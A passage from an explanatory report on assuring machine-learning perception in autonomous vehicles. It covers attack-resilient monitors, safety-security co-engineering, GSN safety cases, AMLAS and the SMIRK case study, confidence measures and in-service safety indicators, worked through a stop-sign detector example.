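When this condition fails, the monitor can still switch to the fallback whenever any state consistent with the measurements is too close to danger. In a simulation with an overload limit of 1, this rule kept the load deviation to 0.58. A monitor that used the attacker's preferred state as its estimate never switched, and the deviation reached 52.9. However, an attacker who can push the system close enough to the limit can force the fallback at any time.

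Noise makes the cautious monitor switch more often. To avoid needless interruptions, it needs

*γ* ≥ 2*v* / (*τ* − *τ*₀)

where *v* is the maximum noise, *τ* is the level at which the monitor switches, *τ*₀ is the level up to which the learned controller should run freely, and *γ* measures how clearly the uncorrupted channels reveal a dangerous change. Al-Eryani's example network, with *γ* = 0.913 and a gap of 0.1 between the two levels, can tolerate noise of up to about 0.046.

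Designers can make the condition easier to meet in two ways. They can have the monitor work out only what matters for safety. In a six-cell network, watching the total load instead of every cell raised the number of corrupt channels the monitor could tolerate from one to three, although some other choices made no difference. They can also add measurements that the attacker cannot forge. With two trusted counters inside the base stations, the monitor could tolerate one corrupt phone channel, and with three it could tolerate corruption of all six.

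The proof applies to linear systems with known equations and a fixed set of corrupted channels. A car's speed and distance during a few seconds of braking roughly fit these assumptions, so the condition is a useful check for a braking guard. The network's numbers, however, do not apply to a car. Engineers also need to count channels by the route an attacker would take. If three speed readings pass through one gateway, an attacker who controls the gateway controls all three. A shared sensor creates the same weakness, as the laser scanner did in the hypervisor experiments.

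The theorem does not cover stop signs, because no equation predicts whether there is one at the next junction, but the reasoning about two explanations still holds. If the map shows a sign, the camera does not, and an attacker could have altered either, the car cannot determine which is right. It can stop whenever either source reports a sign, but then an attacker can cause an unnecessary stop by fooling only one of them.

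Encryption would not stop someone from manipulating what a device senses. Al-Eryani points out that a phone's owner can create bad reception on purpose, and the phone will report it accurately, so every authenticity check passes. Similarly, a camera can send a genuine image of an altered sign.

### Three ways of working together

The simplest arrangement is for the safety and security teams to work separately and hand over their results. Each team keeps its own methods and standards, but they can easily miss interactions between safety and security. In *Safety Graph*, Podder, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) built a test bench around a widely used simulation of a chemical plant. They searched for a route by which an attacker with a foothold in the office network could rupture the reactor. They found none when the model included only attacks and equipment faults. When they added the plant's safety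 responses, such as diagnostic checks and maintenance modes, they found a route that one of those responses had opened, and they confirmed each step on the test bench. A security team that hands over its analysis before anyone has designed the safety responses could not find such a route.

In the second arrangement, the teams stay separate but meet at **shared checkpoints**. Johnson (2020), in *Assuring Safety and Security*, calls this "independent co-assurance" and applies it in several case studies, including one on an insulin pump. It helped somewhat in linking safety risks to security risks and exposing gaps in how organisations work, but Johnson describes the evaluation as partial. *AQUAS*, by Favaro, Mazzini and colleagues, describes a European project that tried similar "interaction points" in industrial demonstrations. According to the project's summary on CORDIS, the EU's research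 database, encryption or authentication may slow a system enough to make it less safe, and unnoticed conflicts may lead to redesigns or recalls. In the stop-sign car, a security check that delays each detection by 0.1 seconds would use up 1.4 metres of the 9-metre braking margin.

The third option is a **joint analysis**, which *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) proposes for neural-network perception in automated cars. The team describes the system once, identifies hazards and threats side by side, and then compares the resulting safety and security goals.

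Torkildson, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat*, tried three joint methods on a 3-metre model ship:

| Method | Starts from | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMVEA, an extension of FMEA | Components | It took less time and ranks the risks. | It found mostly failures of single components. |
| STPA with STPA-Sec | Control actions | It found problems between components and people. | It can miss security problems that do not affect safety. |
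| CHASSIS | Ways of using the system | It found errors in the order of operations. | Different experts may get different results. |

Torkildson and colleagues concluded that none of the three methods would be sufficient for a system with advanced learning abilities. They used the methods one after another, starting with FMVEA, so their growing experience with the boat may have helped them find more with the later methods. *A comparative study of STPA-Extension and the UFoI-E method* avoided this problem by giving two joint methods to two independent teams, who analysed the same concept for an autonomous ship. It recommends combining the two methods.

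Joint safety and security work does not always save money. *Will safety-security co-engineering pay off?* (2021) used a cost model on two industrial cases, one in space systems and one in medical devices. Quality improved in both, but costs rose in one and fell in the other. The researchers say the results cannot be generalised. Torkildson and colleagues quote a warning from 1999 that a unified approach might hide the conflicts it is supposed to resolve.

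None of these studies compares all three arrangements on one product, so choosing between them requires judgement. For the stop-sign car, shared checkpoints look best, with a joint session on the monitor and fallback, where most of the interactions are. The security team can then challenge the safety team's assumptions without having helped to write them. It makes sense for the teams to meet when the safety team sets the detector's limits, when the architects choose a fallback, before release, and whenever someone reports a new vulnerability.

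### Resolving conflicts

The car slows down in heavy glare, so someone can slow it by shining a bright lamp at it. Suppose one in 10 glare alarms near stop signs is caused deliberately. If the car ignored all the alarms, its detector would miss one stop sign in 400 when the glare was genuine. At the earlier rates of one collision per 100 failures to stop and one severe injury per 10 collisions, ignoring the alarms would cause about 2.3 severe injuries per million alarms. If gentle slowing causes 0.1 severe injuries per million alarms through rear-end collisions, and hard braking causes 10, the car should slow gently.

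The attacker controls how often the alarm sounds, so a low average rate of false alarms is no protection. The team has to make each response low-risk, for example by limiting how hard the car may brake because of glare alone. The safety team records forced slowing as a hazard, the security team records it as a threat, and both entries refer to the same braking limit. Neither team can change the limit without the other's agreement.

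Delaying an urgent security patch leaves cars exposed, but installing it changes the configuration baseline that the test evidence covers. The decision depends on what the patch changes. If it affects only communication software, the team can replay the recorded test on the patched computer. The test's 29,956 signs, at 29 frames each, make about 870,000 frames. Replaying them at 10 frames a second takes 24 hours on one computer, or less than two and a half hours on 10. If every detection is the same and arrives on time, the old results for the detector still apply. The team still has to check whatever else the patch could affect, such as the brakes' response time.

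If the patch replaces the model, for instance because someone poisoned its training data, the detections will change and the team needs new evidence. In the meantime, the team can switch off the vulnerable connection or restrict where the car may drive itself. One named person should make the decision after hearing from both teams. The record should state which evidence still applies, which does not, what restrictions are in force and when they expire. The formal rules for software updates also apply.

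Mechanics and accident investigators need access to the car's computers, and UN Regulation 155 requires data for investigating attacks. But of the 10 published attacks on vehicle components that Breier and Hou examined, seven used a debugging, programming, start-up, diagnostic or update function, and only four targeted a cryptographic calculation. The attacker may also be the car's owner, who has unlimited time and might want to disable a safety monitor they find annoying.

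The teams can settle this by separating read access from write access. A mechanic could read the logs at any time but change settings only while the car is parked, using a temporary permission that is logged. Before the car drives itself again, it would check its software and settings against the configuration baseline. The security team would record the remaining risk as a cybersecurity claim, and the safety case would contain the matching assumption that nobody can change the monitor's threshold through the diagnostic port while the car is moving. If a researcher shows that somebody can, both teams have to reopen their analyses.

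## Joining the evidence in a safety case

The stop-sign team now has data records, test results, a detection rate for its monitor and a threat analysis. None of them shows on its own that the car is safe at stop signs. In the safety case, the team has to explain how they combine, clearly enough for somebody outside the team to find the weakest step in the argument.

### Writing the argument

A useful top claim is specific enough that it could be shown to be false. Testers can check a claim that the car fails on at most one approach in 10,000, but "the detector is safe" is too vague to check. Besides the sub-claims, evidence and assumptions, the team records the context (the conditions and versions the claim covers) and any defeaters (specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument).

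*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an argument as the rule that connects evidence to a claim. For example, a test of 29,956 signs with no misses supports a claim about next year's driving only if the test signs resemble the ones cars will encounter next year.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a common way to draw such arguments. Rectangles contain claims, which GSN calls goals, and circles contain evidence. A parallelogram contains the strategy for dividing a goal, a rounded box contains context, and an oval contains an assumption or a justification. A small diamond marks a goal that is not yet fully supported.

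In a GSN fragment for the stop-sign detector, the top goal, G1, is that the detector, monitor and fallback together fail on at most one approach in 10,000, and on at most one in 1,000 in low sun. Its context is the ODD, the configuration baseline and a definition of low sun. An oval records the assumption that safety engineers derived these limits correctly, which the case for the whole car has to show. The strategy is to calculate the failure rate from the detector's misses and the share of them that the monitor catches, and then to show that the result applies to cars on the road. Four goals support it:

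| Goal | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| G2, data | The test labels are correct, no sign in the test appears in the training data, and 2% of signs in real use are in low sun. | Label checks, lists of signs and a survey of journeys |
| G3, reliability | The detector misses at most 1 sign in 400 in low sun and 1 in 20,000 otherwise. | The test report |
| G4, monitor | The monitor catches at least 60% of the detector's low-sun misses, early enough for the fallback to prevent a failure. | Tests on the detector's actual misses, and timing measurements |
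| G5, security | Cars run the tested software and settings, and nobody has tampered with the data. | Start-up checks, attack tests and access logs |

If all four claims are true, the overall failure rate is 0.02 × 1/400 × 0.4 + 0.98 × 1/20,000, or about one in 14,500. Altered signs need a separate goal, because an attacker can make the resulting failures as frequent as they like.

The four goals depend on one another, even though they look like separate branches. Wrong labels or leaked test signs (G2) would invalidate the miss rates in G3. If somebody has changed the software (G5), the results in G3 and G4 apply to an earlier version of the car.

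The monitor's claim also depends on the detector. Suppose the detector misses 100 of 40,000 low-sun signs and the monitor catches 60 of those misses. Retraining then halves the misses to 50, but it fixes only signs that the monitor was already catching. The monitor now catches only 10 of the 50, so 40 signs still get past both, as before. Combining the new miss rate with the old 60% catch rate would give only 20. A tree diagram makes such dependencies easy to overlook, so the team should record each one as an assumption that names the other goal.

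The support for G2 and G5 can be circular. The data team trusts its images because the security team has found no tampering, and the security team looks for tampering by comparing the images with the data team's records. An attacker who changed both the images and the records would go unnoticed. Keeping a copy of the records where the data team cannot edit them breaks the circle.

### Looking for reasons to doubt the argument

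Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, has long objected that safety cases invite confirmation bias. If engineers have to argue that a system is safe, they will look for evidence that it is and pay less attention to evidence that it isn't. She would rather they tried to show that it is unsafe.

The main reply is to make the search for defeaters part of the work. Three examples for the stop-sign fragment show how different they can be:

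- An engineer finds that the monitor misses glare reflected from a wet road, so G4 may be false.
- Forty signs in the test set turn out to be in the training set too, so the evidence for G3 is unreliable.
- Slowing down helps only if the detector eventually finds the sign. If glare hides it for the whole approach, the car may cross the line slowly, so G1 does not follow from the other goals.

A team can answer a defeater with evidence, change the design, or accept what remains as a residual doubt. The third defeater probably requires a design change, such as adding a map or restricting the ODD. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) criticizes one leading method for having assessors ignore minor residual doubts when they weigh the evidence. Many minor doubts could add up to a serious one, so the team should also review them together.

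It is unclear how well this counters the bias. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) quotes the computer scientist John Rushby and colleagues as saying only that a systematic search "may be an effective way" to probe a case. The people who wrote the argument are also poorly placed to find its flaws, which is one reason for independent assessment.

At least the method allows a safety case to fail, and a case that ends with an incomplete argument has still served its purpose. Feakins and colleagues drew a GSN argument for the spoken-command system Talk2Drive and concluded that they could not complete it. For instance, they left the goal for a safety monitor incomplete because they could not say how the monitor would work.

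### The six stages of AMLAS

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, provide a process for building the part of the case that concerns a learned component. Each of its six stages ends with a GSN argument, for which the guidance supplies a pattern:

| Stage | Main claim of the argument | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
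| 1. Scoping | The component meets the safety requirements that the system's designers gave it, in the defined environment. | Descriptions of the system, component and environment |
| 2. Requirements | The team translated those requirements correctly into requirements for the model, and the model meets them. | Expert reviews and simulations |
| 3. Data | The data is good enough for developing and verifying the model. | Data requirements, a log of how the team produced the data, and validation results |
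| 4. Learning | The team chose and trained the model appropriately. | A development log and internal tests |
| 5. Verification | The model meets each requirement on data that its developers have not seen. | Independent tests or formal proofs |
| 6. Deployment | The component still meets its requirements inside the system, and will continue to do so in use. | Integration tests, a log of erroneous behaviour, and monitoring |

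The lowest-level claim in the stage 2 argument, that the model meets a particular requirement, is also the top claim in the stage 5 argument. The data and learning arguments connect at marked points where a reader needs grounds for confidence in how the team made the model. After a poor result at any stage, the team may have to return to an earlier one.

For the stop-sign detector, stage 1 would include the fragment's assumption that the limits given to the component are correct. By design, AMLAS leaves the proof of this to the system's safety case. It also leaves users to develop some of its own claims, such as the claim that the test computer is sufficiently like the one in the car. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, add that AMLAS relies on manual work and does not fully cover components that keep learning during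 use.

### SMIRK, a published safety case

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published what they believe is the first complete application of AMLAS by people who did not invent it. SMIRK is an automatic emergency brake for pedestrians that exists only in a simulator. When the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, a monitor checks whether the pedestrian looks enough like the training data, and simple rules check whether the result is physically plausible. The car brakes only if the detection passes these checks.

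The ODD is deliberately easy: a rural road in clear daylight with the sun overhead, a car travelling at up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even so, the case contains all 34 items that AMLAS prescribes, from requirements to test logs. Engineers from a company that had not developed the model verified it on 208,884 simulated images, with these results:

| Requirement | Detector alone | Detector and monitor |
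|---|---|---|
| Correct detections in at least 93% of images within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians in at most 7% of images within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections in at most 0.1% of images within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Two or more misses in at most 1% of five-frame sequences within 80 m | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produced too many false detections, and the monitor solved that problem. But the monitor also rejected real pedestrians, which raised the share of misses within 50 metres about 18-fold. Within 80 metres it removed 307 false detections and 2,762 correct ones.

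The last row shows a mistake in the safety case. The written requirement allows two or more misses in up to 1% of sequences, but the testers applied a limit of 3%. The complete system meets only the looser limit.

In the published breakdown by type of pedestrian, 2,546 of the 2,762 correct detections that the monitor rejected showed adult men. The only adult man in the verification data was a construction worker. Nobody in the training data wore construction clothing, which may be why the monitor classed him as unfamiliar. If each pedestrian figure appeared in about a third of the close-range images, the system missed him in 8% to 9% of images within 50 metres. That exceeds the 7% limit, but the averages do not show it. Borg and colleagues instead identify children as the weakest group.

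A wrong rejection matters more than a single missed frame because SMIRK treats a rejected object as an anomaly in every later frame. In tests of the whole system, the car braked for the construction worker in all four scenarios that included him, but four scenarios are too few to be conclusive.

Those tests covered 25 scenarios with pedestrians. The car braked in all of them and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres away. In 13 further scenarios, simple shapes such as cones crossed the road, and the car correctly did not brake. Even if the 25 scenarios had been a random sample of real use, braking in all of them would show only that the system fails to brake in less than about 11% of cases.

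The safety case uses the monitor to support three claims: that the component rejects false detections, that the system monitors erroneous inputs and outputs, and that it responds acceptably to them. The test results support the first claim well. The second is only partly true, because the monitor can only cancel braking and so does nothing about pedestrians the detector missed. The third depends on an attentive driver, because the system responds by leaving the driver in control.

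The case also lacks a link between its requirements and a tolerable number of collisions. The 93% comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues checked that it suited their system but did not derive it from a risk target. They exclude security. They also warn that the simulator contains only what somebody has put there, so the images have little of the clutter that could cause false detections on a real road. They say that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

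SMIRK therefore shows how much work a complete safety case for a component takes, but not that such a brake would be safe. Its public requirements and results are a great strength, because without them outsiders could not find the looser limit or the problem with the construction worker.

### Whole-system approaches

SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments) is another method from the University of York. It starts with where the system will operate and which scenarios could be hazardous, then covers the system's design, its failures and what happens when it leaves its intended conditions. AMLAS is used to assess whether the stop-sign detector meets its limit of one failure in 10,000. SACE supplies the argument for the main assumption in AMLAS, that this limit is low enough, and also covers what the car does when the sun takes it outside its ODD.

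The BIG argument (Balanced, Integrated and Grounded) is broader still. Feakins and colleagues describe it as a comprehensive argument about a system's safety that includes ethical questions throughout the system's life. For the stop-sign car, one such question is who bears the risk. Slowing down in glare protects people at the junction but increases the danger to drivers behind. If faded signs are more common in poorer districts, a low average miss rate could also hide an unfair distribution of harm. In such a broad case, a failed safety claim may be harder to notice among the others.

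Assurance 2.0 is mainly about the quality of the reasoning. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby introduced it in a manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which limits arguments to five kinds of step and requires an active search for defeaters. The stop-sign fragment could use all five:

- **Concretion** makes a vague claim precise, as when "safe enough at stop signs" becomes "fails on at most one approach in 10,000".
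- **Substitution** replaces one claim with another that does the same job. The team tests the detector on a computer in the laboratory and applies the result to the car.
- **Decomposition** divides a claim, here into low sun and all other light.
- **Calculation** combines the two miss rates into one.
- **Evidence incorporation** connects a claim to something like a test report.

Each step needs a side claim that explains why the step is valid. For the substitution, the side claim is that the detector produces the same results on both computers. If nobody can support that claim, the laboratory tests do not support the claim about the car.

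Chen and colleagues apply Assurance 2.0 to an end-to-end driving system from the British company Wayve. They divide the work into requirements, verification and the period after deployment, and then into 15 stages. For each stage, they ask about the people, tools, methods, materials and working environment, and how the team checked each one. This produces at least 150 smaller cases, which they manage in spreadsheets.

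Chen and colleagues' approach makes it harder to forget a topic, such as who approves a change to the requirements, but the published examples contain no driving results. The evidence that the right people tested the system is their CVs and a check of their qualifications, and the evidence for monitoring is documented techniques and audit reports. This shows that the company has a sensible process, but the car could still miss stop signs. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their qualitative checks are insufficient for complex evidence.

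A large safety case that consists mostly of documents about other documents can create false confidence. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case had become a paperwork exercise. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they missed serious dangers in its design.

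Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, focus them on risks, and have the people who knew and operated the equipment help write them. For the stop-sign car, that would mean putting the low-sun results and the open defeaters on the first page and the CVs in an appendix.

### One case or several

The strongest reason to have a single case is that it lets different specialists see when they rely on the same thing. The stop-sign car uses a map to catch signs that the detector misses. If the map company builds its map from stop signs that the same detector has reported in other cars, the map will tend to lack the signs that the detector usually misses. The detector team and the map company could each write a convincing case without noticing this, but it should be obvious to anyone who reads both. A single case also exposes conflicts, such as a security patch that delays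 the brakes.

However, separate cases have advantages that a single case can lose:

- **Independence:** the monitor team is more likely to challenge the detector's results if it did not help to write the argument for them.
- **Competence:** few people can judge training data, brake hydraulics and cryptography equally well.
- **Confidentiality:** a supplier may refuse to reveal its training data, and a security case may describe ways to attack the car.
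- **Reuse:** a supplier can offer one detector case to several carmakers.

Assume-guarantee contracts can connect separate safety cases by using one case to show that another's assumptions hold. For example, the detector supplier promises to miss at most one low-sun sign in 400, assuming a particular camera, a clean lens, a confidence threshold of 0.50 and 10 frames a second. The carmaker's case has to show that the car meets all of these conditions. If the car processes only five frames a second, the third detection comes 0.2 seconds later, which uses up 2.8 metres of the 9-metre braking margin. Checking the contract reveals the mismatch before anyone relies on the supplier's result.

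A contract can show only what its writers thought to include. The detector supplier probably would not mention the map, because its promise does not depend on one. Contracts should therefore also list shared data, sensors, tools and suppliers, even where nobody sees a problem.

A short overall case with separate cases beneath it seems best for the stop-sign car. The overall case would contain the top claim, the failure-rate calculation, the shared assumptions and the conflicts between teams. One named person would own it and have the right to inspect the confidential parts or appoint someone else to inspect them. If a supplier allows neither, the carmaker should treat the supplier's promise as unsupported and limit what the component can do.

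### Can a number express confidence?

A manager who has to approve the car may want to know how confident the team is in the whole argument, but the answer depends heavily on how the team calculates it. Suppose assessors are 90% confident in each of the four goals that support G1. If the goals are independent and all have to be true, confidence in G1 is the product of the four figures, 66% (0.9⁴). If the assessors take an average, it is 90%. If they then find that the start-up checks do not work and cut their confidence in the security goal to 10%, the product falls to 7%, but the average is still 70%. The average is misleading, since confidence in G1 should not be that high when the car may be running untested software. The product is not reliable either, because the four goals depend on one another.

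In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA published a review of proposed methods for calculating confidence in this kind of argument. They found that the methods could produce implausible results, and that supporters usually defended them with an illustrative example instead of an experiment or a study of past cases. They concluded that the methods needed more validation before anyone used them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

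Bloomfield and Rushby also reject a single score. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), which builds on their work, describes three perspectives: positive support for the claim, doubts and objections against it, and residual doubts. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that in many situations assessors will work qualitatively, dealing with defeaters until they judge that none remains a significant source of doubt. Qualitative judgement is more honest than a made-up percentage, but two assessors may disagree, and it is harder to tell when confidence has declined.

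This criticism does not apply to the statistics in a test report, such as the 95% confidence that comes from testing 29,956 signs without a miss. But that 95% accounts only for sampling error, not for unrepresentative signs or incorrect labels, so it should not be used as the confidence in the safety case's top-level claim. Data from cars in use can later update the miss rate, under similar conditions.

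### Signs of a weak case

When several teams contribute to a safety case, they can easily count a monitor's effect twice. Suppose the detector team reports a miss rate of one low-sun sign in 1,000, having already subtracted the 60% of misses that the monitor catches. The system team assumes that this is the detector's own miss rate and subtracts 60% again. The failure rate in the safety case is then one in 2,500, when the real rate is one in 1,000. Reviewers can prevent this by asking for the detector's results with the monitor switched off.

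Other warning signs include:

- The limit in the test report is looser than the one in the requirements, as in SMIRK.
- The evidence comes from an earlier version of the model, or from a different camera, and nobody explains why it still applies.
- An assumption has no owner. "The lens is clean" is useful only if someone has to keep it clean or the car can detect dirt.
- Most of the evidence is about procedures and qualifications, with few measurements of what the car does.
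- There is an overall result but no separate one for low sun or temporary signs.
- The case records no defeaters at all, or it records only ones that the team has already answered. For a camera that has to find stop signs in low sun, this probably means that nobody looked very hard.

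## Monitoring the system in service and updating the safety case

Some defeaters appear only once the cars are on the road. For example, a town replaces its signs, a supplier changes a lens coating, or 6% of signs turn out to be in low sun instead of 2%. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) requires that a safety argument never be invalid after deployment, and treats evidence from the field as the main source for revising it. Nobody can fully meet that standard, because a team learns that a claim has become false only after some delay, so the practical aim is to keep that delay short.

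### Choosing indicators

A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a measured quantity with a threshold, and breaching the threshold calls into question a claim in the safety case. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires SPIs. The link to a claim matters because companies measure many things that have little to do with safety. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) gives smooth cornering, which passengers like, as an example.

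To choose an indicator, the team starts from a claim and asks what observation would show it to be false. It then sets a threshold, states how much driving the threshold applies to, and names the person who has to act on a breach. For the stop-sign car, the results might look like this:

| Claim | Indicator and threshold | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misses at most 1 low-sun sign in 400. | 25 or more misses in 6,000 low-sun signs | The head of the detector team |
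| 2% of signs are in low sun. | More than 3% in any city over a month | The reliability analyst, who recalculates the overall failure rate |
| The monitor reacts to glare early enough. | More than 1 glare alarm in 100 starts within 44 metres of the line | The head of the monitor team |
| The car fails on at most 1 approach in 10,000. | 18 or more failures in 100,000 approaches | The safety manager, who can restrict the whole fleet |

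The thresholds are set higher than the claims to allow for chance. A detector that misses exactly 1 low-sun sign in 400 will miss 15 in 6,000 on average. It would reach a threshold of 16 misses 43% of the time, but a threshold of 25 only about 1% of the time. With the threshold at 25, the team still has an 84% chance of noticing if the miss rate doubles. Diemert (2026), in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, prefers several levels of concern to a single threshold. The team could add a warning at 20 misses, which chance alone would trigger about one time in eight.

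It is easy to set a threshold too tightly. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, describe an aircraft that uses a camera to taxi, with a failover that should disengage the learned component when that component goes wrong. The failover worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, and they allow it two failures in 10 taxi operations. A failover that still worked 75% of the time would breach this threshold in almost half of all sets of 10 operations.

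Even with good thresholds, the absence of a breach is weak evidence that the safety case still holds. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) points out that a claim can be false while its indicator shows no breach, and that a large safety case has too many claims to give each one an indicator.

### Leading and lagging indicators

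A lagging indicator changes only after something has gone wrong, such as a car running a stop sign or hitting another car. A leading indicator is meant to change beforehand.

Suppose 1,000 cars together pass 10,000 stop signs a day. At the failure rate calculated in the safety case, about one in 14,500, a car fails to stop about twice every three days. With the collision and injury rates assumed earlier, the fleet will have a collision about every five months and a severe injury about every four years. If the failure rate doubled, it could take more than a year to detect this from the number of collisions. UL 4600 therefore requires more than lagging indicators such as collision counts.

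A good leading indicator for this car is the distance at which the detector confirms each sign. If the detector normally confirms signs at 48 metres but a growing share of confirmations come at 40 to 43 metres, close to the 39-metre limit, every car is still stopping but the margin is shrinking. Almost every sign adds a measurement, so a change would show up within days.

A leading indicator may predict nothing, so UL 4600 recommends comparing its predictions with the lagging results. If late confirmations become rarer while failures to stop become more common, the cars are probably failing to stop at signs that the detector never confirms. The indicator misses these signs because they have no confirmation distance to measure.

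### Finding misses without ground truth

All of this assumes that somebody can count the misses. Testers have ground truth, labels that show where the signs really are, but a car on the road has only its own sensors and perhaps a map. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a car cannot directly measure its probability of missing a pedestrian. It suggests substitutes such as the model's uncertainty, the weather and the time of day, which show when misses are likely but not whether one has happened.

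False detections are easier to find than missed objects because people notice when the car brakes for no reason, so *Failing to Learn* (2017) concentrated on missed objects. Later frames can reveal many of these misses. If the detector first finds a sign at 20 metres, the sign was also there at 48 metres, so software can go back through the recording and mark the earlier frames as misses. For signs that the detector never found, the team needs other evidence, such as the map, a human driver who braked, or a larger model that re-examines the video offline.

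*LFA* (2026) trains a network to flag frames in which the detector has missed an object. A training frame counts as an error if the detector missed even one labelled object in it. Earlier methods used the average score for the frame, which can hide a single miss. Such a network could help reviewers choose which frames to check first, but it learns from human labels, which can also omit objects. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) rechecked samples from four public image collections. The corrected labels reduced the share of missing objects by 50% to 72% but were still incomplete. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022) linked laser-scanner data to human labels over time to find objects that labellers had missed entirely. It found one error that an internal audit had missed.

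The overlap between two imperfect sources can give an estimate of how many misses neither reveals. Suppose the map reveals 40 misses in a week, the larger model reveals 30, and 12 appear in both lists. The map reveals 12 of the model's 30, or 40%. If it reveals the same share of all misses, the total is about 100. The two lists contain 58 different misses, so about 42 are in neither. The estimate assumes that the sources are independent. If both tend to reveal the easy cases, such as permanent signs in mild glare, the true total is higher.

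### Updating confidence after each second of driving

Many runtime monitors report only constraint violations and, as Herd and colleagues note, usually give no measure of confidence in how often the component fails. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, attach such a measure to a claim and update the measure as the car drives. Their example is a detector for traffic cones at roadworks, which they ran in a simulator.

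Subjective logic divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With *r* observations for the claim and *s* against it, they are

belief = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2)

In testing, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. In the simulator, a monitor then checks 10 frames at a time. A frame is a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. The monitor turns the 10 results into a second opinion with the same formulas and uses it to update the first in two steps:

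1. **Fusion** adds the new evidence to the old. Ten frames without a violation raise the belief by less than 0.0002.
2. **Refutation** moves some of the belief to disbelief if there were violations, and leaves the uncertainty unchanged.

The refutation step comes from Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Defeaters into Subjective Logic-Based Quantitative Assurance Arguments*. Herd and Heinemann describe the penalty as proportional to the belief that a violation occurred. If the share moved is equal to that belief, the update gives these results, compared here with an ordinary Bayesian update that simply adds the 10 frames to the test counts:

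| Latest 10 frames | Belief | Disbelief | Bayesian estimate of the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.956 | 0.043 | 95.6% |
| No violations | 0.956 | 0.043 | 95.6% |
| One violation | 0.876 | 0.123 | 95.6% |
| Ten violations | 0.159 | 0.841 | 95.2% |

In the simulations, belief in the claim dropped after violations and recovered slowly. A run with repeated violations ended with lower belief and less uncertainty than it started with. Belief rose in a run without violations. A short night-time run left more uncertainty because it provided little evidence. Herd and Heinemann started these runs with extra uncertainty because the test data might be flawed, so the opinions in them would have moved more easily than those in the table. The simulator also supplied the true position of every cone, which a real car would not have.

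Herd and Heinemann depart from the Bayesian update because a violation should prompt immediate action, while its absence is only weak evidence of safety. The last row of the table supports this choice. After 10 bad frames in a row, which might be a second of near-blindness, the Bayesian estimate has hardly changed because 2,440 earlier test results outweigh the 10 new ones. The estimate moves faster when there is less earlier evidence. In Denney and Pai's taxiing example, four failures in 10 operations reduce the estimated reliability of the failover from 75% to 71%.

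However, the penalty counts every violation as evidence against the claim, even though the claim allows some misses. Suppose the car sees one cone at a time and the detector misses 4.3% of them, as in testing. If the misses are independent, about 36% of the 10-frame windows will contain a violation. Under the same assumption about the penalty, belief will fall below 0.5 after about 20 windows on average, even if nothing is wrong with the detector.

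The monitor can also overrate the detector. A detector that misses four out of 10 cones in every frame never reaches the threshold of half, so belief in its performance keeps rising. The monitor's published logic also counts a frame with no cones as a success. After 10 violations, restoring the belief to 0.9 would take about 18,000 successful frames, and the car could collect them all on a road with no cones.

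It would be better to keep two numbers. A Bayesian estimate for each situation, such as low sun, can feed into the failure-rate calculation in the safety case. A separate alarm, based only on recent frames that contain something to detect, can prompt immediate action. Belief after a penalty no longer estimates how often the detector succeeds, so it does not belong in that calculation. Herd and Heinemann suggest acting only when a drop in confidence persists, which would prevent some needless reactions but give up some of the speed that justified the penalty.

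### Re-evaluating the argument automatically

Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ReSonAte*, recalculate the risk of a collision while the vehicle is moving. They begin with a bow-tie diagram, which has threats on the left, a loss of control in the middle and consequences on the right. Barriers stand between them. In their simulated car, one threat is a pedestrian crossing the road. The first barrier is the learned driving software and the second is radar-based emergency braking. The basic calculation is

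rate of harm = rate of the threat × chance that each barrier in turn fails

The chances depend on current conditions. Blur in a camera image weakens the first barrier, and rain weakens the second. The researchers estimated these effects from simulations, including 300 for the barrier against other vehicles. *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2022), a follow-up by the same Vanderbilt University group, describes storing such estimates in lookup tables for the car. If the calculated risk exceeds a limit, ReSonAte can mark the corresponding goal in the safety case as invalid and trigger a response such as stopping the car.

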